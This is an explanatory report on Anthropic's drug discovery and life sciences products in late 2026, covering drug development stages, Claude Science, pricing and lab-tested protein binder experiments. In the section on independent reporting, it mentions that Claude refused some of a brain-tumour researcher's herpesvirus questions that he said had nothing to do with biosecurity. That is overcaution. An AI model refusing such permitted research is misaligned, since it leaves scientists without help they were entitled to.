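# Anthropic's drug discovery and life sciences business in November 2026

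## How medicines are developed and what CBS News reported about Anthropic

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, in business since 2021, that makes the Claude family of AI models. Its customers include drug companies, and it has had its own drug discovery programme since the summer of 2026. Megan Cerullo wrote in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks* (20 November 2026) that Anthropic now has to show investors it can keep growing and make a profit, and that it plans to do so by curing some of the world's worst diseases. According to the report's summary line, experts see lucrative commercial opportunities in Claude Science, the company's research workspace.

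The shares had begun trading the day before. Anthropic and its selling stockholders offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and the price closed at $97.17 on 19 November, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Anthropic was the first major AI laboratory to go public. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026). Profitability is an open question at that valuation, as Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

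Cerullo's evidence for the plan is a passage in the prospectus, the document that a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic says it believes that AI will "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine". *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the whole sentence, which also lists diseases that AI could "potentially" cure: cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. The sentence states a belief about AI in general and gives no date for the cures or revenue from them. The link between curing disease and earning a profit comes from CBS's opening. Anthropic also reports in the prospectus that it has begun to make biological discoveries with Claude, including a molecular machine that might become a tool for gene editing. Chief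 executive Dario Amodei went further, telling investors that AI could cure cancer within a decade, a timeline that the German politician Karl Lauterbach and a number of doctors call impossible, according to *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic's motives may not be purely financial, because it is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Lloyd Price, a partner at Nelson Advisors, which arranges mergers in digital health, called AI companies' move into the life sciences "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play" in Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026). Price thinks the companies want new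 revenue and also a better reputation with a public that associates AI with environmental and security risks.

A cure has to go through the same long development process as any other medicine, whatever the motive behind it, and most drug candidates fail.

### From a disease to a candidate drug

Most drugs work by attaching to a molecule in the body, usually a protein, and changing what it does. Researchers call that molecule the target. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme the liver needs to make it.

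Drug development therefore starts with the choice of a target. Researchers use genetic studies, patient tissue and published experiments on cells and animals to form a hypothesis that blocking or boosting a particular protein will help people with a particular illness. Forming the hypothesis costs far less than testing it, because a wrong one may not be disproved until patients are given the drug. Vas Narasimhan, who heads the Swiss drugmaker Novartis, considers this the biggest challenge in the field, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. A company can make an excellent molecule against a protein that has little to do with the disease.

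Once they have a target, chemists look for a molecule that acts on it. They can test large collections of existing compounds against the target in a laboratory, or they can design a molecule to fit its shape. Molecules that bind to the target are called "hits". Some are small chemical compounds of the kind used in pills. Others are biologics, which are much larger molecules such as antibodies. Of the 46 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2025, 12 were biologics and 34 were chemical entities, including peptides and short strands of genetic material, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*.

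A hit is rarely fit to be a drug. It may bind too weakly to the target, bind to a dozen other proteins as well, or break down in the liver within minutes. Chemists make many variants to fix such faults. Researchers also work out how the body absorbs and metabolises the compound and how patients should take it, which the Florida Department of Health counts among the basic tasks of this stage. The work is slow because improving one property can worsen another. For example, a change that strengthens binding to the target can also make the molecule insoluble or toxic. Many programmes end here because no variant is good enough in every respect.

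The surviving candidates go into preclinical testing, which covers all the company's work on a drug before any person takes it. *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung*, a review of early human testing, lists the materials used: cell lines, organoids (small lab-grown tissues), chips that imitate an organ, and animals. *D3 Receptor-Targeted Cariprazine*, an account of how one antipsychotic drug was developed, gives the usual order of steps. Researchers first look for an effect in animals that have some version of the disease. If they see one, they check for harm in several species. The company then patents the molecule in the largest markets, chiefly the United States, the European Union and Japan, since few investors would pay for trials of a drug that a rival could copy. In the United States, the last step is to apply to the FDA for permission to begin human research.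 The application must include the animal results and toxicity data.

Hepatitis B Foundation's *The Drug Discovery, Development and Approval Process* reproduces an industry chart in which 5,000 compounds enter preclinical testing, five reach human trials and one is approved. The chart is old and undated, so these numbers are orders of magnitude at best. It gives a total development time of 12 to 15 years. Trials and regulatory review take eight and a half of those years, which leaves three and a half to six and a half for the work described so far. The chart does not include costs.

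### Human trials

Trials in people come in three phases. In phase 1, a small number of volunteers, usually healthy, take rising doses while doctors watch for harm. In phase 2, patients with the disease take the drug, and investigators look for a first sign that it works and for the right dose. In phase 3, investigators test the drug on many more patients at the intended dose. Because these trials are larger and longer, they can reveal side effects that are rare or slow to appear, and they supply most of the safety data.

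In the table below, the numbers of participants and durations come from the Hepatitis B Foundation's chart. The shares for phases 1 and 2 come from *Clinical Trials 101*, a primer on Emory University's website, and the share for phase 3 comes from the FDA.

| Phase | Participants | Typical length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 healthy volunteers | 1.5 years | about 70% |
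| 2 | 100–500 patients | 2 years | about 33% |
| 3 | 1,000–5,000 patients | 3.5 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the three shares together would be a mistake, because it is unclear whether each is a share of the drugs that entered that phase or of all the drugs that started phase 1. Estimates also vary. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, gives historical success rates of 40–65% for phase 1 and about 40% for phase 2.

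Phase 2 deserves the closest attention because it is the first real test of the original hypothesis about the target. Phase 1 trials in healthy volunteers can show that a drug is tolerable, but not that it treats a disease. According to TrialSearch's *What Are the Phases of Clinical Trials?*, drugs most often fail in phase 2 because they work less well than investigators expected, because they are too toxic, or because similar medicines already on the market leave little room to sell them. TrialSearch is a commercial site and a weak source, but the first reason it gives fits Narasimhan's worry about targets.

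Estimates of the overall odds are lower than the old chart's one in five. Narasimhan puts the industry's success rate at 8%. For cancer drugs, the 2026 review cites an estimate by Sertkaya and colleagues that less than 5% get through all three phases. If Narasimhan's figure counts drugs that enter human trials, as such figures usually do, a company has to start trials of about twelve drugs for each one that reaches patients.

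Those failures account for much of the cost of a successful drug and are one reason published cost figures differ so widely. A full clinical programme for a new molecule costs between $161 million and $4.54 billion in 2019 dollars, according to the cariprazine paper. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that the three phases for a cancer drug take 10.8 years and cost $670.8 million on average. That figure includes spending on failed programmes and the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere in the meantime.

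Trial design also affects how long development takes. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* gives 6.7 years as the typical time for a phase 2 trial followed by a phase 3 trial, somewhat longer than in the old chart. It compares this with a trial in ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles. That trial combines the two phases and tests several drugs at the same clinics under the same rules. Adding a drug to it costs about $21.2 million and takes 37 months with 160 participants, less than half the usual time. The doctors saved this time by organising the trial differently, not by finding molecules faster.

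### Review and manufacturing

A company whose drug succeeds in phase 3 asks the regulator for permission to sell it. In the United States, it files a New Drug Application. The application contains all the animal and human data, the company's analyses of them, and information on how the drug behaves in the body and how the company makes it, according to an FDA glossary in a California Courts file. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and it can refuse one that lacks a required study. It aims to act on at least 90% of applications for standard drugs within ten months. Monitoring continues after approval in what the agency calls phase 4, which involves several thousand more patients.

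Manufacturing work runs alongside the later stages of development, and problems with it can cause an effective drug to fail. Laboratory chemists make only milligrams of a substance. *Overview of Drug Development* explains that a factory must produce the same substance in commercial quantities, with tightly controlled impurities, a stable shelf life and consistent batches, and that the company must document each step so that inspectors can verify it independently.

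The FDA approved an average of 25 new drugs a year between 2000 and 2010 and about 50 a year between 2018 and 2024, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*, which attributes the slightly lower total of 46 in 2025 to the change of US administration rather than to the industry itself. Narasimhan estimates that the big drug companies together spend $150 billion to $200 billion a year on research and development. Dividing that by 50 approvals gives $3 billion to $4 billion per new drug. This figure is rough, because smaller companies also bring drugs to approval and some of the money goes on new uses for old medicines, but it explains why a drugmaker would pay well for even a modest improvement in a drug's chance of success.

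### General and specialised AI models

Companies that want such an improvement can use two different kinds of AI model. One kind, the protein structure predictor, predicts where each atom in a protein is likely to be once the protein chain has folded, based on the chain's sequence of amino acids, which are its building blocks. Developers train it on structures that scientists have already worked out by experiment. The prediction is useful because a drug has to fit some pocket or surface on its target, and finding the shape by experiment can take months. OpenFold3 is a model of this kind. Boltz-2 also estimates how tightly a small molecule will bind, and Evo 2 does comparable work on DNA sequences. None of these models can read a research paper, choose which protein to study or notice that a data file has its columns in the wrong order.

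Claude is a general model that Anthropic trained on text and computer code, and it produces both. When other software runs that code and returns the results, Claude can carry out a long job in steps, such as searching a database, writing an analysis script, and using error messages to correct the script before running it again. Much of modern biology consists of work like this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has become popular among computational biologists, according to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). The Allen Institute, a nonprofit bioscience research organisation, wants AI agents mainly for particular bottlenecks, such as data analysis that can take its scientists months.

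A drug company may well want both, because each can do things the other can't. If a team needs a small protein that attaches to a target, a general model can collect the published research on the target, propose a site on its surface, and write a program that sends several thousand candidate sequences to a structure predictor. The predictor returns a shape and a confidence score for each. The general model then ranks the results, discards the poor fits and drafts the order for the laboratory. Claude Science works in a similar way. It connects to Evo 2, Boltz-2 and OpenFold3 through a toolkit from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Anthropic Enters the Health-Care Arena* (2026), and a coordinating agent passes tasks to more specialised agents.

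The two kinds of model also fail in different ways. A structure predictor can give a confident prediction for a protein that folds differently in a living cell. A general model can misread a paper or write an analysis that runs without an error message but contains a mistake. Only a physical experiment can settle whether a model is right, so when Anthropic used an internal research model to design proteins that bind scorpion toxins, it had outside laboratories check the work. Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience tested 211 of the designs, according to Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026). Such tests show whether a molecule binds its target, but not whether that helps a patient. For most drugs, the first solid evidence of benefit to patients comes in phase 2.

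## What Anthropic sells to drug companies

Anthropic sells drug companies access to Claude and software that connects it to scientific databases, laboratory records and computing power. Its life sciences products run on the same general models that other business customers use, but change which data and programs those models can access. The first product, Claude for Life Sciences, came out in October 2025, and the second, Claude Science, in June 2026. A discounted plan for teams of scientists followed later in 2026, but drug companies can't buy it.

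### Claude for Life Sciences

Anthropic says scientists mostly used Claude for single tasks, such as writing statistical code or summarising papers, before the company launched Claude for Life Sciences. The product added connectors to scientific platforms, ready-made task instructions, a prompt library and help from Anthropic's specialists.

The connector to Benchling, a platform where laboratories record their experiments, is one of the more useful for a drugmaker. A chemist can ask what the team already knows about a compound and get an answer with links to the notebook entries. Other connectors give access to research papers in PubMed, journal content from the publisher Wiley, and 10x Genomics software for analysing individual cells. Connectors now cover human trials too, and Anthropic's *Getting Started with Claude Science* lists Medidata, a supplier of clinical trial software, and ClinicalTrials.gov,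 a US government register of more than 500,000 studies.

Anthropic's "skills" are ready-made folders of instructions and scripts that Claude loads when a task calls for them. The first one for biologists cleans up data on gene activity in single cells. In a sample request in Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams*, the user tells Claude to discard any cell with fewer than 200 active genes, more than 6,000, or more than 15% of its genetic material from mitochondria. Very low counts often come from broken cells, very high ones from two cells stuck together, and a large mitochondrial share from dying cells. A careful biologist would apply such filters anyway, but the skill makes Claude apply them the same way each time, so a colleague can repeat the analysis.

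Anthropic also advertised the product for drafting study protocols, consent documents and regulatory submissions. Nearly everything in this first offer was analysis or paperwork, but Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of biology and life sciences, told CNBC that he wanted Claude to handle "a meaningful percentage" of the world's life science work, as it already does with coding (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

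Anthropic started with data analysis and regulatory documents partly because they are the parts of drug development most like programming, where a computer can run Claude's code within seconds to see whether it works. A model can shorten the weeks that scientists spend reading, calculating and writing between experiments, but cells still take time to grow and patients still have to take the drug for months. The three phases of human trials last seven years in the industry chart described earlier, and faster paperwork would remove little of that time.

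Companies could buy Claude for Life Sciences through Anthropic's website or Amazon's cloud marketplace, and Google's marketplace was due to follow. Consulting firms including Deloitte, Accenture and PwC help customers adopt it. The product has no separate price, because its connectors and skills come with Anthropic's ordinary paid plans.

### Claude Science

On 30 June 2026, Anthropic released a test version of Claude Science, a desktop application in which Claude carries out whole analyses. It can search more than 60 scientific databases, according to Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026). Each figure comes with the code that produced it, a description of the software environment and the full conversation. Anthropic's *The Claude Science product guide* (2026) reports that 79% of the researchers Anthropic interviewed named trust and reliability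 as their main barrier to using AI, so the company has a commercial reason to stress this record.

Manifold Bio, which designs medicines that home in on a particular organ, used the application to choose targets for its latest experiments. A wrong target may not show up until phase 2 trials. For each tissue, Claude Science assessed whether a candidate target sits on the surface of the cells, how it moves within them and whether acting on it would be safe. It then ranked the candidates by criteria that Manifold had learned from its unpublished data.

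The application runs on the customer's own computers, so a company doesn't have to upload its datasets. But when Claude reads part of a file to answer a question, the application sends that part to Anthropic, which retains it, according to Anthropic's documentation.

A large drugmaker would also run into several restrictions:

- Claude Science is off by default for companies, and an administrator has to enable it. Anthropic tells customers covered by US health privacy rules to keep protected patient information out of it, which excludes much of the data from human trials.
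- Conversations stay on each employee's computer, so most of the company's central data controls don't reach them, according to Anthropic. If the company wants to connect an internal database, it must make the connection reachable from the internet or request a secure tunnel, a feature still in preview.
- Some of the public databases forbid commercial use or require attribution. Anthropic leaves it to customers to check the licences.

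By 2 December 2026, Anthropic had stopped offering the desktop application for download and was moving Claude Science into the main Claude product. It says access to the separate application will end soon but gives no date.

### Plans and prices

Anthropic includes Claude Science at no extra charge in its Pro and Max plans for individuals and its Team and Enterprise plans for organisations. Claude Science shares usage limits with the customer's other work in Claude, and those limits reset every five hours and every week. A long analysis can reach a limit and stop partway through unless the customer has agreed to pay for additional use.

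The table shows the options for groups. The prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists*, which lists both regular and discounted rates.

| Plan | Who can buy it | Price per person per month |
|---|---|---|
| Team plan for scientists | Research groups of up to 25 at universities and nonprofits | Standard: free; premium: $15 |
| Team | Organisations, including drug companies | Standard: $20; premium: $100 |
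| Enterprise | Larger organisations | Seat price, plus charges for usage on some contracts |

Premium seats allow five times as much use as standard ones. According to Anthropic's plan comparison, Enterprise customers who buy through its sales staff can pay by invoice and get incentives for committing to a level of spending. For a drugmaker with thousands of employees, those negotiated terms probably matter more than the list price.

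The plan for scientists started with 10,000 seats. The head of a research group has to apply. The discount lasts for 12 months, after which seats renew at the plan's price at that time. Anthropic also offers up to $50,000 in credits for individual research projects. At the regular rate, 10,000 standard seats would bring in $2.4 million a year, so Anthropic is giving up little revenue to introduce Claude to people who may later work for drug companies. Biologists and chemists on the plan can use only Opus-class models for professional biology, because Anthropic blocks it in the more capable Fable models.

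### A structure prediction from start to finish

Nvidia has published a worked example of how Claude Science divides a job between Claude and specialised models. It concerns two proteins from *Paracoccidioides lutzii*, a fungus that causes disease in people. One, Seh1, folds into a propeller-like ring of blades with a gap in it, and the user wants to know whether the other, a little-studied protein called C1HCX1, fills that gap. This is basic biology, but a drug team could take the same steps to find out how its target fits together with another protein.

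The user needs a computer with a powerful graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs AI models, and about 700 GB of storage. Most of that space is for UniRef30, a database of protein sequences. The user imports Nvidia's skills into Claude Science, enters an access key and asks Claude to install a sequence search tool and the structure predictors OpenFold3 and Boltz-2. Claude asks for approval before connecting to them. The specialised models then run on the user's own machine.

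The user first asks Claude to download both protein sequences from UniProt, a public database, and to search UniRef30 for related proteins in other species. Claude finds 202 sequences for each protein, aligns them, and pairs those that come from the same species. If a change in one protein regularly accompanies a change in the other, the two changed spots may touch, and the structure predictors can use that clue. The user tells Claude to stop and report if it can't make the paired alignment, rather than quietly substituting another kind.

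Next, Claude sends the alignments to OpenFold3 and asks for two predictions, one of Seh1 alone and one of Seh1 with its proposed partner. It then repeats both with Boltz-2. Each program returns a three-dimensional structure and a set of confidence scores. The score for the contact between the proteins runs from 0 to 1, and is 0.85 with OpenFold3 and 0.82 with Boltz-2. When Claude repeats the predictions without the alignments, as the user asked, the scores fall to 0.14 and 0.19, so the high scores evidently depended mostly on the clues from other species in the alignments.

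Finally, Claude overlaid the predicted structures. The core of Seh1 shifted when the partner was present by less than 0.7 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. Both models placed the same part of C1HCX1 in the gap. In the predicted structures, therefore, the partner completes the propeller without reshaping it.

Nobody has confirmed this in a laboratory, and Nvidia calls the result a hypothesis. The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both used the same sequences and learned from known protein structures. The example reproduces a prediction that other researchers had already published, so it shows that the tools work together, not that they can discover something new.

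#### What the scientist approves

Claude Science shows a permission card when Claude needs a new kind of access, such as to a folder or a website. Anthropic says the card for a job on the laboratory's own computing cluster contains the command and the script.

A scientist without a suitable GPU can rent one from Modal, a cloud computing company. The card then shows the type of machine and the maximum time that Modal could bill for. Anthropic warns that there is no spending ceiling and that closing the application doesn't stop a job. By default, a forgotten job can run for 12 hours. Renting many machines speeds up tasks that can be split among them. Modal gives the example of a gene-editing experiment that switches off every enzyme in the human kinase family, which includes many cancer drug targets. Claude has to check each editing guide against the whole human genome for accidental matches,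 and hundreds of rented machines can do this in minutes.

Scientists now approve fewer steps than they did at launch. Since 21 October 2026, "auto mode" has been on by default wherever it is available, letting Claude run code and call connectors without asking each time, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026). Companies can disallow it.

The standard Boltz-2 and AlphaFold2 skills send protein sequences to a public server to generate alignments, unless the user provides their own. This could be a serious leak for a company that hasn't yet patented its molecule. Nvidia's version avoids this by searching a local copy of the database, which is why it needs so much storage.

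#### What the scientist checks

Another agent, the reviewer, compares Claude's statements with the record of what ran. It looks for results that Claude never computed, numbers that don't match their source file and citations that don't support the claim. According to Anthropic, it doesn't repeat the analysis or judge whether the method suited the question. In the fungus example, the reviewer could catch a misreported confidence score, but a scientist would still have to decide whether C1HCX1 was a sensible partner to test and whether the prediction justified a laboratory experiment.

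### A trial protocol and a safety summary

For documents, Anthropic directs customers to Claude Cowork, its tool for office tasks, and the version of Claude that works inside Microsoft's programs. Another version of Anthropic's *Claude for Life Science Teams* includes a sample protocol (the plan that investigators must follow in a trial) for a phase 2 trial of a fictional Parkinson's drug. Claude looks up FDA guidance, finds 12 comparable trials on ClinicalTrials.gov and uses them to draft the design. The draft assigns 120 patients to a low dose, a high dose or a placebo for 24 weeks and measures the change in their movement symptoms.

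The sample also shows why a statistician has to check such a draft. It assumes that the drug will improve symptoms by five points on a scale with a standard deviation of eight points, and that 15% of patients will drop out. It puts the chance of detecting that improvement at 80% with 40 patients per group. By the standard formula for comparing two averages, an 80% chance requires about 40 patients per group to finish the trial, so the company would need to enrol about 48 per group, or 144 in total. If it enrolled 40 per group and 34 finished, the chance would fall to about 73%. A more elaborate statistical analysis might justify the smaller trial, but the draft doesn't describe one. The mistake matters because a trial that is too small can make an effective drug look like a failure.

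Anthropic labels the document a draft for review by statisticians and regulatory staff, who could make such corrections. The same web page has a sample safety summary for regulators, about an invented phase 1 trial with 48 volunteers. Claude compiles it from reports of side effects and laboratory results. In the sample, three volunteers had raised levels of a liver enzyme, and Claude recommends liver tests at weeks 2, 4 and 8 of the next trial. The percentages in the sample are correct. Such summaries are easier to check than a trial design, because a reviewer can trace every number to a source document.

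### Coefficient Bio and the research partnerships

Anthropic has also bought expertise in biology. In April 2026 it acquired Coefficient Bio, a start-up working on AI for drug discovery, reportedly for $400 million in stock. Coefficient had about ten people, so Anthropic was presumably paying for the team and its know-how rather than for an established business. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic released Claude Science and began its own drug programmes.

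Fortune reported in 2026 on Anthropic's research partnerships with the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a nonprofit that funds biologists across the United States and runs its own research campus. Neither is a drug company, but the partnerships are useful to Anthropic because they give it access to working biologists who have large datasets, hard problems and the skill to notice when Claude is wrong.

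Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, used Claude Science to build a system in which some agents read thousands of papers and write sections of a literature review, while others check the text and citations. Such a review used to take his team as long as two years. Anthropic reported at the launch that Lecoq now has about ten, many of them more than 100 pages long. His team was still working with experts to improve the agents that do the checking.

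### Customers' praise and measured results

Anthropic's sales pages carry about twenty testimonials from the life sciences industry, including from Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk. Many describe hopes; Genmab's chief medical officer, for instance, writes that the partnership "will empower" its teams. Some come from companies such as Benchling and Veeva, which sell products that work with Claude and so have an interest in its success.

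A few testimonials include numbers. Sanofi's chief digital officer says about 60,000 employees use an internal Claude-based assistant every day. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, says Claude Code lets it work up to ten times faster in some cases. These numbers measure adoption and the best cases in programming, not whether the companies find better drugs or get them to patients sooner.

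Independent reporting is more mixed. Mackenzie interviewed three scientists for *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, an article in the magazine The Scientist. Two had received early access from Anthropic, and all three planned to keep using the application. Stephen Francis, who studies brain tumours at the University of California, San Francisco, said that Claude often suggested the same next steps he had in mind and a few he hadn't thought of. He had earlier told Anthropic that some genetic analyses took a tenth of the usual time and that his group had validated the results.

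Lecoq found occasional mistakes in the reviews, and Claude couldn't read papers behind paywalls. He thought Claude needed to get better at weighing the quality of studies rather than counting how many support an idea. Claude refused to answer some of Francis's questions about herpesviruses and brain tumours, although he said the work had nothing to do with biosecurity.

Measured results are scarcer. When it launched Claude for Life Sciences, Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 4.5 model scored 0.83 on Protocol QA, a test of understanding laboratory procedures, compared with 0.79 for the human baseline and 0.74 for the previous Sonnet model. Nvidia says its skills raised the share of tasks that AI agents completed correctly from 60% to 100% in internal tests. Both companies were testing products they wanted to sell, and neither test showed that the products could help produce a drug candidate.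 Anthropic has since published evidence closer to drug discovery. *Claude accelerates protein design* describes protein design experiments, and *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) presents case studies from six partner organisations.

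## How Claude performed in protein design and chemical analysis tests

On 18 August 2026, Anthropic published two experiments that came closer to drug discovery than the tests accompanying Claude for Life Sciences. Claude designed proteins that attach to drug targets in the first, and interpreted raw measurements from a chemistry laboratory in the second. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) covers both, and *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) gives the full method and data for the first. Amir Shanehsazzadeh works for Anthropic, which also paid the two outside laboratories that tested the proteins.

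### How Claude designed the proteins

The proteins were minibinders, single chains of 50 to 120 amino acids designed to bind to a target. Finding one is an early step, roughly equivalent to finding a hit, and has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target.

Anthropic chose 16 targets and obtained usable measurements for 15 of them:

- Signalling proteins: TNFα, VEGF-A and the latent (inactive) form of GDF-8.
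- Receptors on the surface of cells: PD-L1, TREM2, IL-7Rα, TrkA and EGFR.
- Viral proteins: BHRF1 and glycoprotein G from the Nipah virus.
- Enzymes or parts of enzymes: Cas9, 15-PGDH and RBX1.
- Two proteins picked as tests rather than for their biology: BBF-14, which doesn't exist in nature, and maltose-binding protein, from the bacterium *E. coli*.

The sixteenth target, the mature form of GDF-8, clumped together during testing, so Anthropic left its 120 designs out of the results.

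Opus 4.8 and the restricted Mythos Preview each used Claude Science to design proteins against 14 targets at once in a single 48-hour session, with up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. Mythos Preview also worked on every target separately, in 24-hour sessions with up to 2,500 chip-hours each. Opus 4.8 had separate sessions for only three targets.

Shanehsazzadeh wrote the models a prompt of about 16,000 words. A third of it is scientific guidance: the stages of a design campaign, the tools for each stage, the criteria a design must meet and a reading list. The rest explains how to pace the computing budget, delegate work to sub-agents and verify results. Anthropic revised those parts over trial runs until Claude could reliably work for a day or two, then left them unchanged. Claude also had internet access, a library of papers and an account for renting chips. The prompt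 identified each target but didn't specify a binding site or supply a starting protein.

Claude made the design decisions. It read up on each target, chose a site on the target's surface and installed publicly available design programs. Some generate a backbone, the path that a protein chain takes through space, and others produce a sequence of amino acids that should fold along that path. Claude then ran structure predictors on each design together with its target, kept the designs with the best confidence scores and refined many of them in further rounds. It delivered 30 designs per target, ranked from most to least promising.

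During the sessions, people approved access requests and restarted crashed sessions but gave no scientific advice. That supports Anthropic's description of the campaign as autonomous, although a good deal of human expertise had already gone into the prompt. The experiment measured how well Claude carries out a specialist's written procedure, and a biologist who typed a one-line request might get a worse result.

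### How the laboratories tested them

Adaptyv Bio, in Lausanne, made all 1,320 designs for the 15 targets without living cells. Twist Bioscience, in California, made 1,260 of them in human cells, each joined to a piece of an antibody. Both companies fixed the designs to a sensor, washed the target over them at several concentrations and recorded how much stuck and how quickly it came off. Neither knew which model had produced a design or how Claude had ranked it. Twist needed less than three weeks, according to Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders*. The design stage had taken only one or two days.

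The two laboratories agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. Claude models, directed by Shanehsazzadeh, then combined the two sets of results into one verdict per design, using a rule set after both laboratories had reported. It isn't ideal for Claude to help evaluate its own work, but the effect was small. The combined verdicts classified 354 designs as binders, compared with 336 from Adaptyv's results alone.

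### Hit rates and affinity

Of Claude's 1,320 designs, 354 bound their targets, an overall hit rate of 26.8%. Claude found at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets, though Shanehsazzadeh calls two of the 14 marginal. Only three of 90 designs bound BBF-14, all weakly, and one of 30 bound 15-PGDH.

| Model and format | Targets | Binders / designs | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets at once | 13 | 88 / 390 | 22.6% |
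| Mythos Preview, all targets at once | 13 | 104 / 390 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 15 | 158 / 450 | 35.1% |
| Opus 4.8, one target at a time | 2 | 4 / 90 | 4.4% |

The last row covers only TNFα and latent GDF-8, both hard targets for Opus 4.8. It includes 30 extra TNFα designs that Shanehsazzadeh picked from Claude's candidates using a fixed rule.

A hit rate counts weak binders and strong ones alike, but a drug usually has to bind strongly. Chemists call the strength of binding affinity and measure it with the dissociation constant, KD, which is the concentration of binder at which half the target molecules have a binder attached. For a simple one-to-one binder, the general formula is:

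fraction of target bound = C / (C + KD)

Here C is the concentration of the binder. If C is 10 nanomolar (nM), a very dilute solution, a binder with a KD of 10 nM will occupy 50% of the target, one with a KD of 1 nM will occupy about 91%, and one with a KD of 1,000 nM will occupy only 1%. A tighter binder can therefore work at a lower dose, which reduces the risk of side effects and the cost of manufacture.

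Anthropic counts a KD below 10 nM as high affinity. Ninety of Claude's binders met that standard, about 7% of all the designs tested, and 42 of those had a KD below 1 nM. A few of these values overstate affinity because five of the targets consist of several joined protein units. One molecule of such a target can attach to two neighbouring binders at once, which makes it seem to bind more tightly than it would to either alone.

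In the three large campaigns, 49% of the designs Claude ranked first bound to their targets, compared with 28% of all the designs it ranked. A team that tested only the top five designs per target would have found a binder in 27 of 41 attempts. The ranking predicted binding about as well as the structure predictors' confidence scores, on which Claude had largely based it.

#### RBX1, TNFα and maltose-binding protein

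Claude's most striking success was against RBX1, which helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. When Mythos Preview was working on this target alone, 40% of its designs bound, compared with 3.7% of comparable entries in an open competition that Adaptyv had run on the same target. Adaptyv also tested a fresh copy of the winning entry alongside Claude's designs and measured a KD of 45 nM for the winner and 3.9 nM for Claude's best design. By the formula above, at a concentration of 10 nM, Claude's protein would occupy 72% of the target and the winner would occupy 18%.

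Humira, one of the best-known arthritis drugs, works by blocking TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation. TNFα is a difficult target because a binder has to fit a groove between two of its three units, and several expert groups had reported no binders. Opus 4.8 designed 12 binders in 90 attempts, and three of them also attached to the mouse version of the protein, which is useful for animal studies. The more capable Mythos Preview produced none in 60 attempts.

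Anthropic said it didn't know why Opus 4.8 did better. Luck may explain the lead as much as any difference between the models, because each campaign ran only once and used a different mix of design programs. Eight of the 12 successes are variants of a single backbone, which accounts for most of Opus 4.8's lead.

None of the 90 designs against maltose-binding protein bound, although a known binder did in the same Adaptyv test. The protein has a smooth, water-loving surface that is hard to bind. Claude could not have told from the designs' confidence scores which targets would fail, and for a drug company that is more troubling than the failure itself. The median scores for the three least successful targets were 0.68 to 0.70, hardly lower than the 0.72 for VEGF-A, where 60% of the designs bound.

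### How far the comparisons hold

Anthropic ran the single-target sessions to see whether Claude would do better if it concentrated on one target. Mythos Preview's hit rate rose from 26.7% to 35.1%. Those figures cover different sets of targets, but on the 13 targets common to both, the rise was slightly larger, from 26.7% to 36.7%. The improvement could also be due to extra computing. A single-target session had up to 2,500 chip-hours, compared with about 890 per target when 12,500 hours were divided among 14 targets. Shanehsazzadeh accepts that the experiment can't separate the effect of focus from the effect of having 2.8 times as much computing available.

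Anthropic compares all these hit rates with the 10–15% it calls typical today, which it calculated from Proteinbase, a public collection of protein designs. That range is a fair guide to what other designers achieve, but their targets and budgets were different. Claude's hit rate ranged from zero to 80% depending on the target, so the choice of targets can easily change an average by ten points.

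Adaptyv's competitions are a better comparison because the same laboratory measured the entries with the same method. The table pools all of Claude's sessions on each target.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
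| Nipah glycoprotein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Adaptyv wrote that Claude's hit rates surpassed those of all Adaptyv's competitions. The first four differences are too large to be chance, but the last two could be, and the 15-PGDH comparison rests on one success on each side. Adaptyv also has an interest in the result because it sells laboratory tests to people who design proteins with AI.

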